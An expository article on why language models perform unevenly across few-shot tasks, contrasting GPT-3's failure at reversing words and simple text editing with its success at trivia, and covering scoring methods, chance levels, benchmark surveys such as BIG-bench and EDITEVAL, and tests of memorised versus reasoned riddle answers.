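# Uneven few-shot performance in language models: failure at simple text editing, success at trivia and riddles

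## How a model is given a task by example, and how it is scored

A language model has uneven few-shot performance when, given a few solved examples of each task in its input, it does well at some tasks but fails at others that people would call easier. The standard example comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The model scored 71.2% on a trivia test but 0.44% at correcting words spelled backwards. Such a system is usually called jagged, because its successes and failures do not follow the order of difficulty people expect. The training and use of models have changed a good deal since GPT-3, but the gap still raises the question of what success on one task implies about success on another. Any answer depends on what a model receives when a tester gives it examples, and on how its output is judged correct.

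### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. To produce an answer, whether one word or ten pages, the model adds one piece, takes the lengthened text as its new input and predicts again (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

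The model receives text as tokens, which are usually whole words or fragments of words. In GPT-3's scheme, a token averaged about 0.7 of a word. The model therefore does not normally receive a word as a row of letters, which affects how it handles spelling.

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The model works through a very large collection of text, predicting each next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models built at the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities that were trained on as many as 5.9 trillion. The model is trained only to predict text in this phase, so any ability it has at trivia or spelling backwards by the end is a by-product of that training.

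Before GPT-3, the common way to get a language model to do a particular task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labeled examples of that task, which changes its weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The instructions or examples go in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, and they have no effect on later prompts that don't include them. Whether this counts as "learning" is disputed, and Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples teach a model something new or help it recognize a task it had already encountered in pretraining.

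### Two prompts

Below is a prompt for reversing words. It uses the same instruction as Brown and colleagues, but with three solved examples instead of their hundred.

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
nedrag = garden
stcejbo = objects
yrarbil = library
taefed =
```

The model receives all five lines as a single run of tokens, and only the layout separates the examples from the test. It must continue with "defeat" and then stop. The instruction does not mention reversal. The testers used the same instruction for four other puzzles, in which they rotated a word's letters, shuffled them (in an easier and a harder version) or put stray punctuation between them. Only the examples show that these words are spelled backwards, which most people would notice by the second example.

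Reversing a word is a character-level task, meaning that the answer depends on the word's individual letters. It is also about the smallest possible text-editing task, in which the model must return a given text with a specified change and leave everything else intact. It requires no outside facts, because the last line of the prompt contains every letter of the answer.

A trivia prompt looks much the same. The one below adapts a question about Scotland from a prompt in *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its model, and a question about a painting from the test given to GPT-3.

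```
Answer these questions:
Q: In Scotland, what is a bothy?
A: House
Q: In which modern country did ancient Troy stand?
A: Turkey
Q: Which 20th-century artist painted "Nude Descending a Staircase"?
A:
```

The model must continue with "Marcel Duchamp". The examples contain no information about him and at most show the form of a good answer, a bare name or noun followed by a new line. The task is obvious, but the model has to supply the name from its weights. The reversal prompt looks similar but makes nearly the opposite demand, because it contains the material for the answer and the model has to work out what to do with it.

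Both are few-shot prompts, because several solved examples come before the question. A one-shot prompt has one example, and a zero-shot prompt has only the instruction. For GPT-3, "few" typically meant 10 to 100, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. Brown and colleagues kept one-shot as a separate condition because it resembles the way people often explain a job, with a description and a single demonstration. They also thought zero-shot prompts were sometimes "unfairly hard", since an instruction alone can leave even a person unsure what format to use. Without its three examples, the reversal prompt would only ask the model to unscramble "taefed", with no hint about how the letters were scrambled. A failure on that zero-shot prompt would be weaker evidence of a poor grasp of letters than a failure after a hundred examples.

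### Models that continue text and models that follow instructions

The 2020 version of GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that it had only been pretrained. A base model continues a prompt with likely text, which may not be what the user wanted. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and added invented replies. Putting three complete news articles before the sentence fixed this. Users of a base model rely largely on examples to convey a task that they could simply request from a model trained to follow instructions.

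Most people now use models that have had further training. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on requests paired with good answers, and they usually follow this with training on human judgments of which answer is better. This changes the weights, but it happens once, before release, and is meant to improve responses to requests in general. The resulting model will normally answer a question even without examples. Solved examples also help it less. *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of models that take images as well as text, found that four or eight examples gave instruction-tuned models marginal improvements or slight losses, whereas some base models gained more than ten percentage points.

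A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Ettinger and colleagues made two versions from the same base, an Instruct version that replies directly and a Think version that first produces a long working-out. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, the working-out can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. In one comparison that Türkoğlu cites, on competition mathematics from 2024, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of working and solved 61.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. In a reversal task, a base model that continues the prompt above in the pattern of its examples has to produce "defeat" straight after the equals sign, whereas a reasoning model can first write t, a, e, f, e, d on separate lines and then go back up the list.

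Examples can even make a model's answers worse. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning best practices*, written for its earlier reasoning models, recommends starting without examples and adding a few only if the output needs them. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Mathstral, a small 2024 model tuned for mathematics. It solved 83.8% of a set of school word problems when the prompt held only the problem, and at most 74.2% when worked solutions from the dataset came first. The paper's explanation is that the model had to imitate the style and layout of someone else's solutions while also doing the sums.

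Most people no longer use the few-shot prompt, which gave this subject its name, to give a model a task. They write an instruction, often with a document attached, and include no solved examples. This is still in-context learning. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for a wide definition that covers any case where earlier text improves the prediction of later text. On their definition, few-shot examples are a rather narrow case beside instructions, explanations and assigned roles. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, treat picking up a simple pattern from a few input-output pairs and applying new knowledge from a long product manual or the statutes of an invented country as separate abilities. The material in their test averages 10,400 tokens per task, five times what GPT-3 could take as input. Much of the early evidence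 on unevenness comes from short prompts, and those results may not hold for long ones.

### Exact match and chance level

Trivia and text editing differ most sharply in scoring, although both are usually scored by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer character for character. Applied literally, this rule is harsh. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) gives the example of a question about where the world's largest ice sheet is, for which the reference answer is "Antarctic" and the response "the Antarctic" scores 0.

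Trivia tests therefore relax the rule. In the standard procedure, which *LLaMA* describes, the scorer cuts the model's output at the first line break, final dot or comma, converts it to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and accepts it if it matches any answer on a list. The list for the Duchamp question includes "Duchamp", "Henri-Robert-Marcel Duchamp", "R. Mutt" (the name he signed on a urinal in 1917) and even "Duchampian". For "taefed" there is only one acceptable answer. Text-editing tests generally cannot relax the rule in this way, because a dropped comma or a changed capital may be the mistake they are meant to catch.

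Even the softened rule misses correct answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) applied it to three sets of trivia questions and got lower scores than a judge gave, because the rule rejects a right answer with extra words around it. The distortion can be much larger. Pushkin and colleagues also tested a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the school word problems, and looked for its answer after four hash signs, which is the dataset's convention. With one example in the prompt, the model scored 3.0%. When they asked it for its final number alone, it scored 86.9%. With sixteen examples, the score under the hash-sign rule rose to 81.1%, so the extra examples had mostly taught the model the convention. Someone who saw only the 3.0% would have concluded that the model could not do arithmetic. Answer format is unlikely to explain GPT-3's failure with reversed words, because GPT-3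 solved other letter puzzles in the same layout, but it is worth ruling out whenever a score is near zero.

Multiple-choice tests often work in another way altogether. In most of GPT-3's, the model did not write an answer. The testers computed the probability that it assigned to each option as a continuation of the question, adjusted for the option's length, and took the highest as its choice. On a few tests they divided instead by the option's probability after a bare "Answer:",

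P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:"),

so that a phrase likely to follow any question at all would not win for that reason. The model only has to rank what is already there, and a model with no relevant skill will still be right some of the time.

The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 1/k when there are k equally likely options. If a model can answer a share s of the questions and guesses at the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/k. The table gives this score for a model with no skill and for one that can answer 40% of the questions.

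| Answer format | No skill | Can do 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 70% |
| Three options | 33% | 60% |
| Four options | 25% | 55% |
| Five options | 20% | 52% |
| Produce a six-letter word | almost 0% | 40% |

"Almost 0%" is accurate for random guessing, since there are about 309 million strings of six letters. Even a guesser who had the list of 10,000 common words from which Brown and colleagues built their puzzles would be right only once in 10,000 tries.

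A score near zero on one task and a score near chance on another can therefore reflect the same lack of skill. GPT-3 scored 0.44% on reversed words and not far from 50% on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Neither score is much evidence of ability, because the second task is a yes-or-no question and GPT-3 did little better than chance. Ranking tasks by raw score will put yes-or-no questions above text editing even for a model that can do neither.

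Exact-match scoring also hides partial skill. A model that gets each letter right 90% of the time, independently, will correctly reverse 53% of six-letter words and 35% of ten-letter words. If it gets each letter right only half the time, it will reverse fewer than 2% of six-letter words. Scores near chance are also noisy. A model that guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so a model that gets 56 right may have no skill. Ettinger and colleagues had this problem while developing their models, because small trial versions can score at chance on some tasks and differ by no more than noise. They pooled related tasks, added questions to the noisy ones and dropped a few.

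None of these corrections lets us infer a score on one task from a score on another. We constantly make that inference about people, and it is mostly safe, since someone who can name the painter of an obscure canvas can presumably also copy out a sentence with one word changed. Whether it is safe for a model has to be tested. Ettinger and colleagues report results for two models of the same size and family, an instruction-tuned one from the previous generation and a newer reasoning model. The newer model scored much higher on a 2024 mathematics competition (80.6% against 4.6%) but lower on PopQA, a test of factual recall (30.9% against 37.2%). The two models differ in pretraining as well as in later training, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it does show that a model can be much better than another at mathematics and still worse at recalling facts.

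## Surveys of many tasks at once

Giving the same model many tasks and comparing its scores is a direct way to check whether skill at one task carries over to others. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020, and other groups assembled larger collections of tasks over the next few years. The models they tested are all obsolete, and their near-zero scores on letter puzzles and text edits don't show how current systems perform. The top models score about 99% on NC-Bench's *Text Editing*, a 2026 leaderboard of 200 models. The old surveys still matter because researchers discovered the uneven performance by testing one model on very different tasks.

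### Five puzzles made from the same words

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 five kinds of letter puzzle, each using the 10,000 most frequent English words of five to fourteen letters. The table shows the share of words that GPT-3 restored exactly with zero, one, and a hundred examples in the prompt.

| Puzzle | Example | None | One | Hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters inserted | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
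| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters cycled | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Anagram, first and last letter fixed | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
| Word reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

Each puzzle had 10,000 words, so GPT-3's score of 0.44% on reversed words amounts to 44 correct answers. With one example instead of 100, it got 48 right, a difference well within chance variation. The other 99 examples therefore did not help with reversal, although they raised the score for inserted characters by 22 points. A few of the 44 may be palindromes such as "level", which the model would get right by copying its input. None of the seven smaller models in the GPT-3 family could reverse words either.

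GPT-3 did far better on the three tasks with cycled or shuffled words than on reversal, though a programmer would expect the opposite. Reversal is a fixed procedure with only one possible result. A cycled or shuffled word does not determine the original in the same way, so the solver has to search through possible arrangements for one that is a word.

Part of the 39.7% score on the easier anagram task may come from copying. The task keeps the first two and last two letters of each word in place, so a five-letter word has only one letter left in the middle and comes out unchanged.

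### Trivia, analogies and sums

On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with the full set. The full set added only about seven points, presumably because a quiz question is easy to recognize. Even with no examples, GPT-3 beat a version of Google's T5 model fine-tuned for this kind of question, which scored 60.5%.

GPT-3 did not do well on all trivia, however. On two other tests of factual knowledge, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, it scored 29.9% and 41.5% with examples, and under 15% on both without. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of these questions was less familiar to the model, and that Natural Questions requires very fine detail from Wikipedia. Testing GPT-3 on Natural Questions alone would have made it seem poor at trivia.

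Brown and colleagues also collected 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A typical one asks which of five word pairs has the same relation as "audacious" and "boldness" (the answer is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy"). GPT-3 got 65.2% right when shown examples, while college applicants averaged 57%.

GPT-3's accuracy at addition fell sharply as the numbers got longer. It answered every two-digit addition correctly, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. A person who made slips at a constant rate per digit and got 80% of three-digit sums right would get roughly 75% of four-digit sums right, far more than GPT-3 did. GPT-3 was also better at three-digit subtraction (94.2%) than at three-digit addition, though most people find addition easier.

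One of GPT-3's clear weaknesses in ordinary language understanding was Word in Context (WiC), which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, and Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings without success. They noticed that it also tended to be weak on other tasks that involve comparing two sentences, such as deciding whether one implies the other. Yet it scored 92.0% on COPA, where the task is to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event.

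The last column below corrects these scores for guessing. It estimates the share of questions that GPT-3 could answer, assuming it guessed at random on the rest.

| Task | Score with examples | Chance level | Estimated share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 92.0% | 50% | 84% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | almost 0% | 80% |
| TriviaQA | 71.2% | almost 0% | 71% |
| Inserted characters | 67.2% | almost 0% | 67% |
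| SAT analogies | 65.2% | 20% | 57% |
| Reversed words | 0.44% | almost 0% | 0.4% |
| WiC | 49.4% | 50% | 0% |

After the correction, WiC falls to the bottom with reversed words, so GPT-3's failures were not limited to tasks involving letters. Its successes also included removing inserted characters, which requires hardly any outside knowledge, so they did not all depend on stored facts.

### The dispute over averages

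Brown and colleagues summarized their results in a graph of the average score on 42 tests, which rises steadily as the models grow. They warned that the graph should "not be seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who worked in natural language processing, argued in the May 2020 post *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* and the discussion under it that few-shot learning had not shown much promise. In one comment, Nostalgebraist wrote that the average did grow with size, but that this "masks the great across-task variance". A language model's error in predicting text falls very smoothly as the model gets larger, but few-shot scores on single tasks do not follow the same pattern. On some tasks, including WiC, they seemed to have leveled off well below the scores of fine-tuned models.

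The results on SuperGLUE, the set of eight language tests that includes COPA and WiC, support this. GPT-3 averaged 71.8, and BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on each test, averaged 69.0. Despite the similar averages, GPT-3 scored 21 points higher on COPA and 20 points lower on WiC.

Nostalgebraist separately criticized the arithmetic tests, whose prompts contained 50 solved sums. If a model can already add, the post argued, it should not need 50 examples to recognize that the task is addition. If the model was instead learning the rules from the prompt, that would be a remarkable ability, and researchers could test for it with an invented arithmetic that the model could not have seen before. The post also complained that the paper had neglected a result more interesting than most of the benchmarks. GPT-3 had used newly defined made-up words correctly in a sentence in all six attempts,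 but nobody had tried this on a larger sample.

Several readers disagreed. The most detailed reply came from dxu, who accepted that performance varied a great deal between tasks but drew the opposite conclusion. Many tasks showed a sudden jump at the largest size, which suggested to dxu that further growth would overcome more of the remaining failures. The clearest case is arithmetic, where the second-largest model, with 13 billion weights against GPT-3's 175 billion, got two-digit sums right only half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. dxu also thought it "a mistake to evaluate model performance on human terms", because a task that is basic for people may not be basic for a network trained on text. Another reader pointed out that someone had already closed half the gap on WiC just by rewording the prompt.

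On WiC, later results favored dxu. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists WiC among the tasks on which performance stays at chance as models grow and then rises well above it. Google's PaLM was still at chance with 62 billion weights but clearly above chance with 540 billion, using about eight times the training computation of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had suggested that a different design of network might be needed, but a larger network of the same general design was enough. This doesn't refute Nostalgebraist's point about averages, because someone who had only the average in 2020 could not have known that models would eventually succeed at WiC, or how large they would need to be.

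### BIG-bench

GPT-3's developers had chosen their own tests. In 2022 Srivastava and several hundred co-authors published BIG-bench (from "Beyond the Imitation Game"), a much larger collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers at many institutions. The tasks range from school-like exercises, such as unit conversion, to odd ones, such as guessing a film from a row of emojis and playing a part in a mock trial.

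The testers ran several sizes of GPT-3, PaLM and a family of Google research models, with a few examples in the prompt or none. According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they also gave the tasks to a group of people who could search the internet. No model beat the best person on any task, but the best model beat the average person on some.

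The most useful result on unevenness is Wei and colleagues' classification of 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed as models grew. The counts here come from the lists in their appendix.

| Change in score with model size | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | General knowledge; facts from Wikidata; English riddles |
| At chance, then rose with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA | 25 | Unscrambling words; sorting words; repeating parts of the input |
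| At chance until PaLM | 42 | Film titles in emojis; cryptic crossword clues |
| No model above chance | 45 | Simple text editing; cycled letters; changing a sentence's tense |
| None of these | 40 | Too noisy, unrelated to size, or worse with size |

General knowledge and riddles are in the first row, and simple text editing, which asks for basic operations on a given text, is in the fourth. Chance performance is practically zero on a task with a free-form answer, so editing's place in the fourth row means that even PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had made almost no progress on it.

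These categories have exceptions. BIG-bench also has a set of riddles in Kannada, a language of southern India, and no model did better than chance on those. Scores rose smoothly on one task in the first row that is surely a kind of text editing too, in which the model must rewrite a sentence to include a given word while keeping its meaning. Wei and colleagues examined the keywords that contributors had attached to their tasks and found no clear trend in which types stay at chance and then rise. Tasks labeled as arithmetic did so less often than the researchers had expected.

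Their sorting was also partly a matter of judgment. Two of the co-authors labeled the tasks by hand, and they acknowledged that "near-random" has no exact boundary. Cycled letters is among the 45 flat tasks, yet in 2020 GPT-3 had scored 21.7% with one example and 37.9% with a hundred on what looks like the same puzzle. Presumably the prompts or the scoring differed enough to turn a partial success into a complete failure.

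A flat score can also hide improvement, so it is weak evidence that larger models are no better at a task. Wei and colleagues took six tasks on which all the smaller versions of LaMDA scored close to chance, and measured the model's prediction error on the correct answers. In word unscrambling, the probability of the right word rose steadily with model size well before the models began to produce it. Scores on all six tasks rose above chance in larger models, so these tasks may not be typical of the 45 on which scores had not.

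*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports scores for DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion weights. With five examples in the prompt, Gopher answered 68.18% of the English riddles correctly, while a version with 7.1 billion weights answered 22.73%, about what guessing among five options would give. Those percentages match 15/22 and 5/22, which suggests that the test was small and that a few more right or wrong answers would change the scores noticeably. Gopher's scores on other BIG-bench tasks ranged from about 12% to 90%.

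DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many weights as Gopher but was trained on about four times as much text. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), it beat Gopher on all but four of the BIG-bench tasks considered and raised the five-example TriviaQA score from 63.6% to 73.2%. Scores on different tasks are therefore related, even though they are uneven, and a model that improves tends to improve on almost all of them. If one model beats another in one area, that is some evidence that it will beat it in others. A model's high score on one task is much weaker evidence that the same model will score high on a different task, because the gaps between tasks can be many times larger than the gaps between models.

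*OLMoE* (2024), a paper on a small, openly released model, has the best side-by-side comparison of recalling facts and handling a given text. In its results table, scores on Wikidata facts run from 67% to about 70%, while scores on Repeat Copy Logic, which gives simple instructions to repeat parts of the input, run from 3% to 19%. Repeat Copy Logic has only 32 questions, so its scores correspond to between one and six correct answers, and differences within that range mean little. But the gap of around 50 points between the two tasks is too large for noise to plausibly explain.

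### Easy tasks and everyday editing

Many BIG-bench tasks are hard for people, so a model's failure on one of them is not necessarily surprising. In the same year, Efrat, Honovich and Levy published LMentry, a benchmark of 25 tasks that people find trivial, such as writing a sentence that contains a particular word, picking out which words in a list belong to a category, and choosing the longer of two words. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, then its latest model trained to follow instructions, made many mistakes that are obvious to a human reader. The failures in the earlier surveys therefore cannot be explained only by tricky or badly explained tasks.

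*EDITEVAL* (Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues, 2024) tested more practical editing than choosing the longer of two words. Its seven tasks were correcting grammar, making a text clearer, making it more coherent, paraphrasing, simplifying, removing bias, and adding new information from a source. The prompts were zero-shot, and the scores are averages over 3 to 11 wordings of each instruction. The models were GPT-3 and its contemporaries, including InstructGPT, the first GPT-3 successor trained to follow instructions. They were already out of date when the paper appeared.

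The main measure, SARI, runs from 0 to 100 and combines scores for how closely the words a model adds, deletes and keeps match a human editor's changes. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues also scored a baseline that returns every text unchanged. Here are six of their ten datasets.

| Task and source of the text | Text left unchanged | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, English-exam answers | 26.7 | 50.3 | 61.8 |
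| Grammar, encyclopedia, news and research articles | 32.3 | 32.1 | 48.8 |
| Coherence, same sources | 31.3 | 26.9 | 35.9 |
| Simplification, Wikipedia | 20.7 | 30.5 | 38.0 |
| Removing bias, Wikipedia | 31.9 | 31.7 | 35.4 |
| Inserting missing information, Wikipedia | 33.6 | 27.2 | 23.6 |

GPT-3 scored below an editor that leaves the text unchanged on four of the ten datasets. The two grammar rows use the same instructions and differ only in the kind of text. GPT-3 improved language learners' exam answers a good deal but, by this measure, did not improve research papers or encyclopedia articles. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on nearly every dataset, but it scored ten points below the unchanged text when it had to insert missing information.

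Removing bias often means deleting a word, such as "excellent" from a sentence that calls Barack Obama an excellent president. For this task the paper also reports exact-match scores, and GPT-3 matched the reference 0.6% of the time and InstructGPT 2.2%. The scoring method explains some of the failure, because the references are edits that Wikipedia contributors happened to make, and a model that removes a different loaded word gets no credit. But it can't explain all of it, because a system trained on the task had reached 45.8%. PEER, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia's edit histories, scored 22.8%. Training on edits evidently mattered more than size, though PEER's training data came from the same source as the test.

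The choice of measure can reverse a result. When correcting grammar in articles, InstructGPT scores 16 points higher than the unchanged text on SARI. On GLEU, a standard measure for grammar correction, the unchanged text scores 86.0 and InstructGPT 82.7, which would mean that the model made the text slightly worse. When writing needs only a few corrections, the unchanged text is already nearly right, and GLEU gives more credit for this than SARI does. A survey's single score for "editing" therefore depends heavily on which measure it uses.

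### From a pattern to a cause

These surveys show that the pattern was real, since it appeared in models from several developers and on tasks from many authors, and the gaps were far too large to be noise. The surveys are much less useful for explaining the pattern, because their tasks usually differ in several ways at once.

TriviaQA and reversed words differ in many ways, including where the model has to find the answer and how strictly the answer is scored. GPT-3 also saw 64 examples of TriviaQA in its prompt and 100 of reversed words. Quiz questions are common on the web and words spelled backwards are rare, so the training data contained far more relevant material for trivia, and it may have included some of the answers word for word. Any of these differences could contribute to the 71-point gap, and the two scores don't show how much each one contributes. Even the comparisons with people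 are loose, because an applicant taking the SAT, unlike GPT-3, does not see a set of solved analogies first.

The five word puzzles come closest to a fair comparison because they share the same instruction, number of examples, scoring rule and 10,000 answers. None of those can explain why GPT-3 restored 67.2% of words with inserted characters but 0.44% of reversed words. The two remaining possible explanations are that reversing a word changes its tokens differently from inserting punctuation between its letters, and that reversed words may be rarer in the training text. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes one factor while holding the other fixed.

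## What high scores on trivia and riddles measure

GPT-3's score of 71.2% on TriviaQA needs explaining as much as its failure with reversed words. The answers to most quiz questions and well-known riddles are on the web, so a model trained on a vast collection of text could have memorized them. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, is a more serious problem for riddles than for trivia. A quiz is a test of recall, but a model that has memorized the answer to a riddle can give it without working it out.

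### What the examples contribute to trivia

In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) corrupted the examples in factual prompts to study what the examples do. In one illustration, they asked Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, for the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg, which is 1939. Some prompts gave each scientist's birth year in a full sentence. Others only listed names and years, so only the examples showed that the numbers were birth years.

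| Examples in the prompt | Answer after full sentences | Answer after a bare list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct years | 1939 | 1939 |
| All or mostly wrong years | 1939 | 2007 |
| People unknown to the model | 1939 | 2022 |

The sentence already conveys the question, so wrong years in the examples did no harm. Without any examples, the model continued the sentence with "Munich in 1939 and obtained". This included the right year, so the model only needed the examples to put the year first. In a bare list, the examples also have to convey the question, so it matters whether they are true. The table covers only one fact, but wrong examples also lowered scores in larger tests of bare lists. Examples about unknown people did little harm in those tests if the list was long enough.

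Even a bare list of examples only directs the model to facts it has already stored. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then names Marie Curie. The model has to use stored facts about Einstein and Newton to work out that the relation is nationality, then retrieve the stored fact that Curie was Polish.

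A stored fact may still be hard to retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually produced it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly.

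Requiring four correct answers out of four is a strict standard, and an ordinary quiz, which asks only once, would show fewer failures. Still, a wrong answer may not mean that the model never stored the fact. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models do worse on facts that appeared only a few times in pretraining. In the leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be stored, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points.

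### Topics on which even the easy questions fail

A quiz score averages over topics, and a model's knowledge can vary sharply from one topic to the next. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) collected 8,640 French multiple-choice questions, 30 on each of 288 topics, from a website that provides quizzes for people. The site labels the questions as beginner, confirmed or expert. The researchers tested 30 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 7 to 70 billion weights. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. The models averaged 60% on beginner questions, 52% on confirmed ones and 48% on expert ones.

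Mosolova and Seddah then gave five French-speaking colleagues the questions from the models' six best and six worst topics. The models scored higher than the people on the best six, which included city nicknames, Alan Turing and Microsoft, and lower on the worst six, which included French cheeses, the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard and the tennis player John McEnroe. On the worst six, the people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to chance at every level.

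Five colleagues are a very small sample, and the paper calls the comparison a pilot. The choice of topics also largely explains the flat line. If a group of models averages about 25% on a topic, it can't score far above 25% at one level without scoring well below that at another. The existence of such topics is a firmer finding, since the same models got 60% of beginner questions right overall. A person who can't answer an expert question about cheese can probably answer a beginner one, but on some topics we can't assume the same of these models.

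Some of the gaps are odd by human standards. All 30 models correctly gave the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. All 30 missed 362 questions, including one about the color of the label on a Belgian beer. If they had guessed independently on every question, there would have been only one or two that all 30 missed. Many models must therefore have tended to choose the same wrong options.

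Missing or inaccessible facts seem to explain much of this. When the researchers gave two of the smaller models a web search tool, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 47% to 79% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 51% to 63%. Contamination probably did not raise the original scores much, because the researchers found only 214 mentions of the quiz site in a 20-terabyte collection of web text. The test included none of the leading closed models, which may have fewer such gaps. Among the models tested, larger ones did better overall but were still weaker on music, films and news than on history and geography.

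### Familiar riddles with one condition changed

Researchers can test whether a model solves a riddle or remembers it by changing the riddle so that the remembered answer is wrong. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, did this with a Chinese-language test called RoR-Bench. Seventeen people collected simple problems from the internet, mostly brain-teasers and puzzles for children. They then changed as few words as possible in each problem so that it needed a different line of thought, not just a different number, and had only one reasonable answer. The test has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs based on images.

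In one original problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same time and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The question is how long they take to meet, and the answer is 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 86.5% on the original text problems and 22.7% on the altered versions. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%, and scores fell by an average of 52 points across all the models. Long reasoning did not help with the altered problems. GPT-4.5, which answers without it, scored 26.6% on them, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1.

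Scores fell as far as they did partly because Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve. A model might also treat the alteration as a typo and answer the question the user probably meant, which is often sensible in everyday use. To test this, the researchers told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be read literally. Scores on the altered problems rose by only five points on average. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and it made some models so literal that they questioned what "fair" meant in a problem about whether a game was fair.

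The researchers next tried adding solved examples. The table shows the average gain on altered problems for nine of the models.

| Added to the prompt | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The original problem with its solution | 5.2 points |
| The same, plus the instruction to be literal | 12.5 points |
| One other altered problem with its solution | 3.8 points |
| Five other altered problems with their solutions | 10.3 points |

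The best score was o1's 49.4%, with the original problem and the literal instruction in the prompt, still 37 points below its score on the originals. The gap remained above 30 points for all nine models. The paper does not establish why the examples helped so little, but the contrast with trivia suggests a reason. Five altered problems can warn a model to expect a twist, but the next twist is different, so the model still has to work out the answer. Including the original problem makes the change easier to spot but also puts the tempting solution in the prompt.

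Remembered answers don't fully explain the failures on altered problems. Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution, and all nine models scored below 14% on these. Adding the literal instruction and one example of an unsolvable problem to the prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's reached only 11%. Many of these failures may come from a general tendency to treat every problem as solvable, which models could learn from textbook exercises without memorizing any particular riddle.

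### Whether the gap has closed

Later tests use different puzzles from RoR-Bench, so their scores do not measure progress since then, but they show whether the failure persists. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles. The leading models were almost perfect on the originals. On the variants, the reasoning model o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and the older GPT-4o 29.5%. Some of the variants are awkward even for people. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur. The stock answer, that the river is frozen, is implausible in hot weather, and the intended answer is apparently that the dog is bald.

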